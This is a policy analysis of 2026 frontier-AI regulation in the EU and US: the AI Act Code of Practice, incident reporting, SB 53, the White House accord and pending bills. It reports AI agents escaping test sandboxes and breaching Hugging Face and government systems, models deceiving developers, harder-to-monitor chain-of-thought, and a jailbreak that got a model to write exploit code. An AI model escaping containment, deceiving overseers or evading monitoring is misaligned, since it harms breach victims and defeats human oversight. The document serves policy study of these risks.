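The company then decides how much risk it will accept. It divides each risk into tiers defined by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, it might start a tier at a 50% success rate on a set of simulated break-ins. The Code also requires a safety margin, partly because testers may have missed some of the model's ability. If better prompting raised the scores of earlier models by 15 points, the company should treat a model that scores 40% as though it could reach 55%, which puts it in that tier. The company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary keep it off the market.

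Each company chooses its own risk tiers, so two companies could disagree about whether the same model's risk is acceptable. Both must justify their tiers to the AI Office, which can compare them. But nobody has set an acceptable probability of catastrophe in advance, and the Code allows risk estimates as imprecise as "moderate".

Some safeguards, such as filtering users' requests or limiting access to vetted customers, are meant to prevent misuse. Others protect the model's weights from theft. The company must be able to withstand attackers including a team of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also treat its own models as possible insider threats and run them in sandboxes, which are computing environments cut off from other systems. OpenAI was meant to be doing something similar in July 2026, so the value of a commitment to use sandboxes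 depends on how well they are engineered.

The company writes a Model Report for the AI Office. The report gives the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable and the conditions under which that reasoning would fail. It also includes the results of all relevant evaluations, at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. The report is due by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office has an interim version and believes that the company is acting in good faith. The company does not need to wait for approval before releasing the model. For its most capable models, it sends an update at least every six months unless little has changed. If a change to a model would undermine the existing assessment, the company must finish a new one before releasing the change.

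Independent evaluators must also test the model. The Code suggests giving them at least 20 business days for most evaluations and, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safeguards. A company can skip this step if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is generous because few organisations can do this work, but a company that uses it must allow for the added uncertainty. After release, the company must give outside researchers free access to the model and may not retaliate against those who publish their findings responsibly. The Code gives outsiders no right to a company's records of an incident, which METR and Redwood Research needed when they investigated the Hugging Face breach.

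If something goes wrong, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm to which the model directly or indirectly led.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

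A company reports an incident once it has a well-founded suspicion that its model is linked to it. The deadline for the first report is later for a death than for a cybersecurity breach, presumably because a breach may still be spreading. The company then updates its report at least every four weeks and submits a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The deadline runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August 2026, so a five-day deadline would have expired by 17 August, 24 days before the company wrote to Services Australia. But OpenAI would have had nothing to report in the preceding eight weeks, when nobody there had noticed the breach. Under the Code, the report goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, and there is no deadline for telling the victim.

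A company might even dispute that it must report a break-in. The Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), covers death and serious harm to health, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not mention, but Samwald and colleagues accept that the Act's definitions prevail in a conflict. A breach that exposed only program files would give a company a good opportunity to argue that it need not report.

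### Who signed, and what a signature changes

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an article on an Arabic-language news site, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the Code's signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

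Meta has not signed the Code of Practice, but it has the same duties under Article 55 as OpenAI, which has. Signing only affects how a company proves that it meets those duties. Signatories can point to the Code, while other companies must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which they have to devise and defend themselves. Signing therefore brings less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

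Adherence to the Code carries less legal weight than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. Samwald and colleagues describe it as less than "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory that follows every measure could in principle still be in breach of the Act.

### Foreign developers and unreleased models

The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states explicitly. It covers a company in San Francisco that sells model access to customers in Lyon, and one in Hangzhou that publishes weights for Europeans to download. Publishing a model openly exempts its provider from some documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk, as Arab48 notes. The rules do not cover a company that never offers its model in Europe, even if criminals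 later use the model against a European hospital.

It is harder to determine how the Act applies to models used only internally. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly counts a model as covered if it supports a service for others behind the scenes. The recital also states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

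Two articles of the Act can be read to exempt testing before release. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose model, and Article 2(8) excludes research before release from the Act's scope, as explained in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* by IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. After the summer's breaches, lawyers cited this exemption to argue that the Commission had no authority over testing.

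A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gave a different answer. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

The policy is sensible, but the Act's text only partly supports it. "Placing on the market" means supplying a model to others in the course of business, and an agent that breaks into a server does not supply a model to anyone. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines that as deliberate testing of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an escape is hardly deliberate. The Commission's better arguments are that Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development" and that providers must notify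 the Commission of a model before training ends. Requiring notice that early would make little sense if no duty began until release.

The strength of the lawyers' argument depends on the model. The exemption for research before release does not help a company much if it was testing a model that Europeans could already buy. It fits well if the company never meant to sell the model, and a recital cannot override an article. Signatories are in a weaker position than other companies because they agreed in the Code to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Code is voluntary, and a court would still have to decide what the Act itself requires.

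### Enforcement since August 2026

During the first year the Commission could ask for information but could not force a company to give it. It had no access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI offered access to one of its new models. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency because the invitation had come "at short notice", according to IAPP. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the Commission's powers began in August, it would ensure it got access if needed.

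In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission explains that it can demand information, demand access to a model for testing, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company that gives false or incomplete answers, or refuses access to a model, risks the same fine. The 7% maximum often cited in the press applies to practices that the Act prohibits. The Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and intends to use its formal powers when these are not enough.

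The Indian Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that on 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers began, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before the public heard. The EU was better informed about these breaches than Australia was about its own, though the companies may have been motivated by the approaching deadline as much as by good will.

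In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, called them the first regulatory move under the Act. The recipients included Chinese companies, which a voluntary arrangement with American developers could not have reached. A request does not imply that a company has broken a rule, and the Commission did not name the recipients.

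According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the panel that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how customers use models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. Constantin relied on the Euronews report and had not verified it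 independently.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed further questions to the two companies in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

That last question matters for the whole system because developers check their models partly by reading the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If this text becomes unreadable, or no longer reflects how the model reaches its answer, a company may not notice that an agent is planning to leave its sandbox. The Code already gives less legible reasoning as an example of what a company should disclose in its Model Report, so the Commission can compare each company's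 answers with what that company has already reported.

As of late November 2026, the Commission was still gathering information. It had sent its first requests within four weeks, which was quick for a regulator with new powers. Whether it can require changes to internal testing will remain unclear until it issues an order and a company challenges that order in court.

### Whether the rules will spread

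Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread without any treaty. Companies want to sell to the EU's several hundred million well-off consumers, so they accept its rules as long as their profits in Europe exceed the cost of compliance. They then follow those rules everywhere if doing so costs less than making a separate version for Europe.

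Some of the Act's duties meet the second condition easily because developers train a frontier model once and serve it worldwide. If a company tests whether its model can help with biological weapons and trains it to refuse, customers in Brazil benefit at no extra cost. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) suggested in 2025 that the Code might indicate the norms that will shape global expectations of developers.

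A developer can, however, limit its reporting to the authority that requires it. OpenAI can report to the AI Office within five days and tell nobody else, which is easier than informing every government. Australia gained nothing from the Code's deadlines in the Medicare case. The size of the EU's market can therefore help spread safer models to other countries, but those countries need their own laws or agreements to get the information.

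The EU's influence is also hard to distinguish from coincidence. Several large developers had published safety frameworks before the Code existed, and the Code built on that practice. When an American company now follows its framework worldwide, the EU may have made an existing practice compulsory rather than introduced a new one. The requirement still has some value, since a company can drop a voluntary practice when a rival gets ahead.

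The main counter-argument is that companies can leave Europe out. Google launched its Bard chatbot in 180 countries in May 2023 but waited until July to offer it in the EU, after questions from the Irish data protection authority. In July 2024 Meta decided not to release a model that could process images in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. These cases show that developers are willing to delay or withhold products, but not that the AI Act makes them do so, because both predate the Act's duties for models and data protection law was the main obstacle. Google's delay also lasted only about two months, and a company that enters the EU after a short delay still has a good reason to comply with its rules.

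The Mythos dispute was about access for public bodies, so it is weaker evidence than it looks, but it did reveal how much Europe depends on foreign developers. In May 2026 the main political groups in the European Parliament warned of this and called for investment in European models, Agence Europe reported. In July the Parliament's internal market committee questioned Anthropic about American control over access to frontier models, according to White, a reporter for IAPP. The EU's large market gives it leverage over a company that is free to sell there, but much less if the US government decides what the company may export, or if European banks need a model so badly that the Commission would hesitate to order its withdrawal.

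### Self-declaration

Uuk reports that three civil-society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to the leaders of the EU's member states. Two members of the European Parliament supported it, as did researchers including Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI. The organisations argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example on computing power and test results.

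Under the EU's rules, the company calculates how much computing power it used to train its model, defines its own risk tiers, runs most of the tests and decides when it has become aware of an incident. Manufacturers of ordinary goods also declare a great deal themselves, but an inspector can buy a lathe and measure its guard, whereas nobody can work out from a finished model exactly how much computing power went into it.

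Virkkunen holds that the EU already has enough tools against AI systems that escape control, as Arab48 reported, and that the Act's rules cover a model's whole life. Much in the Act supports her. The Commission can test a model itself rather than accept a company's results, and it can fine a company for false answers. Employees can use a confidential whistleblower tool, and an employee who knows that the company has understated its training compute is probably a better check than any outside calculation. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a separate channel through which companies that build on a model can complain about its provider.

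The two sides disagree less about the law than about its use. Above all, the letter calls for the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market, all of which the Act allows. It expresses doubt about whether the Commission has the means and the will to do so. Earlier in 2026, the AI Office had just over 140 staff, of whom just over 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. That is little more than one safety employee for each of the more than 30 companies whose answers need review, and the same people would also have to test the models.

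## State laws and federal measures in the United States

American law relies even more than the EU's rules on what developers declare about themselves. In early December 2026, the United States still had no federal statute on frontier models. California, New York and Illinois had each passed a law built around published safety frameworks and incident reports. The White House had a voluntary accord with six companies, and members of Congress had drafted three bills that would go much further than anything in force.

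### What California requires

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to have yearly outside audits and a way to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk but sets no maximum level of risk.

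Under California's law, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The previous section's example model, trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, is subject to the EU's strictest duties but would need more than eight times as much computing to come under California's law. Several duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

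| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review every year; publish changes within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones add their risk assessments | By the time of release |
| Send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
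| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns | Large developers | Monthly updates to the employee |

SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a model could be catastrophic, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. The legislature did not specify what a good answer would be, so a company could apparently comply by writing that it rarely uses outside assessors. But the law makes voluntary promises enforceable, because a company that does not do what its published framework promises risks a civil penalty.

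The company can also change its promise without any official's approval. If it has promised to pause when a model passes a certain test score, it may raise that score as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

California's SB 53 is clearer than the EU's AI Act about models that a company has not released. It applies to the developer when training begins, so lawyers don't need to argue, as they do in Europe, about whether a model is on the market. The developer's framework must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

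The definition of an incident is much narrower, as the Hugging Face breach showed. One of the three categories that require actual harm depends on what the law calls a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The law lists a cyberattack by an unsupervised model as a possible cause, but the attack must be capable of harm on that scale. A developer whose agent stole $500 million from a bank might therefore not have to report it.

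The fourth category, deception of the developer, is the only one that could reveal an emergent risk before anyone is hurt. The legislature reasonably excluded deception during tests designed to provoke it, since developers would otherwise have to report every successful test.

Even if no reportable incident has occurred, California's attorney general could sue OpenAI if the company failed to meet a containment standard it promised in its published framework. This may be a better basis for a case about the Hugging Face breach than the reporting duty, though that depends on how precisely OpenAI wrote the framework.

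The penalty under SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. By comparison, the EU could fine a company with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million. SB 53's penalty also applies only to large developers. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has almost no revenue must still report incidents, but SB 53 provides no fine if it doesn't.

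SB 53 gives stronger protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Once an employee proves that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 itself would not have protected an OpenAI employee who told Services Australia about the Medicare breach, because foreign authorities are not among the permitted recipients.

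California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the list does not include foreign governments. The provision does not mention the summaries of risks from internal use. The office publishes only anonymised, aggregated information, once a year from January 2027. A foreign government that wants to know what a Californian developer has reported must therefore rely on the developer or the US federal government to tell it.

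### Accepting a federal standard

SB 53 contains a small domestic version of the mutual recognition that the EU practises with Turkey. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose is to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare to the office that it will follow the federal standard. As long as it meets that standard, it satisfies California's reporting rules, even if the standard doesn't require reports to California. A developer that makes this declaration and fails to meet the federal standard violates California law.

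The office can designate a federal guidance document, so California could turn voluntary federal advice into a binding duty for any company that declares it will follow that document instead of reporting to the state. The company can revoke its declaration and go back to state reporting. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal document no longer meets the conditions.

The route covers only incident reporting, so a federal standard would not excuse a developer from publishing a framework. Foreign rules do not qualify, so a company that has reported a fatal incident to the AI Office in Brussels must file a separate report in California, even though the EU's deadline is shorter. Other provisions allow some international alignment. Developers must describe how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks, and the state's Department of Technology must consider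 thresholds in those standards when it makes its annual recommendations for updating the law's definitions.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's SB 53 became law. That version would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows, and they will answer to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect in January 2027.

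Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, which California left out. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, reports that auditors will examine developers' compliance every year from 2028. In a compliance audit, auditors normally check only whether a company did what it had promised in its framework, such as running one round of tests for whether a model can help with biological weapons. A company with a weak framework might therefore pass more easily than one with an ambitious framework. Tam also reports that Connecticut has adopted a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

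These states coordinated without an agreement, mostly by copying each other's laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, which also form the core of the EU's Code of Practice. A company can therefore write one framework and adapt it for several authorities. Copying is quick, and later states can correct earlier states' mistakes, as Illinois has tried to do with audits. But each state also has to define what counts as an incident, and a 72-hour reporting deadline does not apply to events outside that definition.

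### The first year of SB 53

In November 2026, ten months after the duties in California's SB 53 began, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a study of the law, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). The study describes the dilemma the law was meant to ease. If legislators act early, they may lock in bad rules, but if they wait for better evidence, harm may occur before they act. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design and disclose their own risk management, while public bodies are supposed to check their claims.

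California has gone further in trusting developers than in checking on them. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the state needs a stronger system of evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also note that models gained unauthorised access to outside databases during the year, a danger that had previously been hypothetical. The state office did not count the Hugging Face breach as reportable, so some of the year's best evidence was not collected under the law meant to generate it.

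Ten months is a short time to judge the law, and the state will not issue its first summary of incidents until 2027. Officials may also have learned something from companies' quarterly reports on internal risks that outsiders can't see. The authors have useful expertise but are not detached observers. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic. Their call for California to strengthen the law carries more weight because they support its basic approach.

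California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026. SB 813 began as a proposal to let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, with some protection in lawsuits for developers whose models passed. AB 1405 began as a proposal for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The two proposals complement each other because a certificate gives little assurance if nobody checks who may issue it.

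Financial auditing shows why auditors should not depend too heavily on one client. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Andersen had a lot to lose by displeasing Enron, and it approved accounts that concealed enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect auditors. Frontier AI companies are few and rich, so an auditor of their models could easily come to depend on one client too.

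### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on "super intelligence" and signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The administration had intervened more directly in June, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models.

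The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord left open the possibility of later regulation. In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

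The force met the companies on 3 December and set the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By the same date, it is to announce how it will introduce controls, including some to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies also "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by then. CNA names SpaceX, which now owns xAI, among the signatories.

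The control on unexpected access responds directly to the summer's breaches, and an auditor hired in December 2026 could start work a year or more before the first Illinois audit. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the milestones the White House announced don't include publishing the results. They also set no standard for reporting incidents, so California has nothing in them to accept as equivalent under SB 53.

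A company that misses a date in the White House's accord breaks no law by doing so, but California's SB 53, which the White House did not want, could help enforce the accord in a limited way. The law prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a large developer publicly claimed that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no auditor had, California's attorney general could seek a penalty.

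### Three bills in Congress

Three federal bills would replace voluntary commitments with legal duties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December 2026, and the SAFE AI Act was only a discussion draft.

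| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Release | Government can block a dangerous model | Every advanced model needs approval | Models must meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary can block release |
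| Pace of development | No direct limit | No direct limit | Regulator can limit growth in capabilities or in the resources used to develop models |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Under MONITOR, a developer would need a licence for each release and could not go ahead until the regulator approved it. If the regulator had only a power to block releases, the developer could go ahead unless officials found a problem in time and justified their decision. Licensing is safer if the regulator is competent and well staffed, but a slow or politically motivated regulator could hold back a harmless model by doing nothing.

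FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that, under the July version, developers would publish transparency reports and send incident reports to an under secretary of commerce. Large developers would also report catastrophic risks from internal use. The under secretary would license the verification organisations, and state attorneys general who opted in could receive the reports and enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day. California's cap is $1 million per violation, with no daily multiplier, so a company that went weeks without reporting could face a much larger penalty under FRONTIER.

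Trahan has been revising the bill since then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that the new version would expand incident reporting. It would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

SAFE has the most ambitious answer to that problem. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, order a company to keep to a limit on how fast capabilities grow and require a specified amount of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

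A limit on the pace of progress is harder to apply than a limit on computing power. Suppose CAISI allowed a developer to raise its score on a set of research tasks by ten points a year. The developer would learn its score only after training the model, when the new capability already existed, and the model could do badly on the chosen tasks while improving on others. Perhaps for this reason, the bill would also let the regulator limit inputs. Officials can set a limit on computing power before training begins, though a better training method might still produce a more capable model than they expected within that limit.

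Another part of SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face is clearly one such third party. Services Australia might be another, but American courts often presume that a statute does not apply to events abroad unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. If the sponsors want the bill to protect foreign victims, its text should say so explicitly.

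SAFE would also require tests before a company deploys a model internally, which is where several of the 2026 breaches began. But most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, so if the bill were enacted in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. Only the commerce secretary's power to order an emergency halt would apply almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. Some delay is unavoidable because evaluators have to be found and trained, but a duty to warn the victims of a breach could start much sooner because it requires no new laboratory.

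A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, might not have covered the event that prompted it. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI named its models as the source of the Hugging Face breach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it applies only to systems a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

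### Federal law and the states

The three main bills would all leave stronger state laws in force, which is a recent change. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, this clause focused on laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft was the best federal safety framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good unless Congress changed that clause. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's rules on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this fast for Congress.

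As introduced, FRONTIER would still have stopped states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Illinois's audit requirement and much of SB 53 fall into those categories. In November Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, which would displace weaker state laws and keep stronger ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the change.

The usual argument for a single federal rule is that fifty different laws would burden companies and that Americans in every state are affected by the same models. This argument is fair, and it also supports international rules. But a federal law can replace state laws only if it exists, and the White House opposed state action when there was no such law. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican, and the bill died there. According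 to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter in June opposing the proposed three-year freeze.

A federal floor suits AI regulation because governments are still learning about the subject. Every developer would have the same minimum duties, and Illinois could still try out audits. Companies would have to keep track of more than one law, but they already do that for the EU.

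Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Senators normally need 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. To override a veto by Trump, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain. Because SAFE would need Republican votes, its single Republican sponsor matters, but her support is far from enough.

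### Is disclosure enough?

Supporters of laws like SB 53 argue that legislators don't yet know which detailed rules would work. AEI, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes California's approach as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without halting the development of a valuable technology. As models improve, a required test can become useless within a year, but a requirement that developers publish their methods stays relevant even when those methods change.

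Disclosure can also improve behaviour directly. Once companies publish their frameworks, researchers can compare them, customers can ask about gaps, and board members can ask why a rival tests for something that their own company does not. Companies also face legal risk if they make false statements. These pressures do not require the state to know more about AI than the developers do, which is a considerable advantage because developers can attract experts by paying several times a public salary.

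One argument against relying on disclosure is that a company can appear safer by looking for fewer incidents. A developer that searches its logs carefully and finds ten break-ins has to explain these embarrassing events, while a rival that hardly looks finds none and appears safer. California's reporting deadline starts running only when a company discovers an incident, so the rule gives the rival little reason to look harder. Requiring companies to monitor for incidents, with an outside check that the monitoring works, would remove some of this advantage.

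Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for every frontier developer, told the Associated Press that it is becoming harder to understand why models act as they do. If a company understands its models less well, even an honest disclosure can be wrong. More detailed reporting would not solve that problem. An auditor would face it too, but can try to reproduce a result and tell the regulator when the company is more confident than its evidence justifies.

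Audits and penalties work together. Suppose a company would save $5 million by hiding a serious incident. If the maximum penalty is $1 million, as in California, hiding it is profitable even when discovery is certain. If the penalty is $1 million a day and the company hides the incident for 60 days, it could owe $60 million. Hiding it then becomes unprofitable if the chance of discovery exceeds 5/60, or about 8%, a level auditors could plausibly reach. Lawsuits and reputational damage would change this calculation, and courts need not impose the maximum, but under California's cap even perfect auditing might not deter concealment.

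The remaining disagreement is about who should do the checking. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification. He wants a competitive market of verifiers that are accountable for real-world outcomes. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he argued that the technology moves too fast for anyone to write perfect rules. A market could try several testing methods at once and would not depend on a single agency's budget.

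Verifiers would have very few customers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five and suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent. If ten verifiers compete for five clients, the lenient ones may win them. Licensing verifiers would help only if the regulator were willing to withdraw a licence after a bad assessment and had enough expertise of its own to recognise one.

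The institute warns that a requirement for tests before release would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity to carry them out. If CAISI could test four models a year and developers released twelve, it would have to delay some, skip some or test all of them superficially. Congress could pay for more evaluators, and with about five companies to supervise, the number needed would be modest by the standards of federal regulation. For now, private verifiers could do routine tests while a public team repeated a sample of them and handled the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, where the government may not want to share what it knows with a contractor.

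## Government testing before release and the dispute over British access

Government testers in the United States and Britain already examine frontier models before release, although no law in either country requires developers to let them. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, does the testing. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request had no legal force, but developers had good reason to take it seriously because three months earlier the US government had made Anthropic take its newest models offline in a single evening. The White House dropped the request in October.

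### The June export controls

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable 5 identified several software weaknesses and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tried, including some much weaker ones, could write the same code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this finding, but it named the models, so others can check the result.

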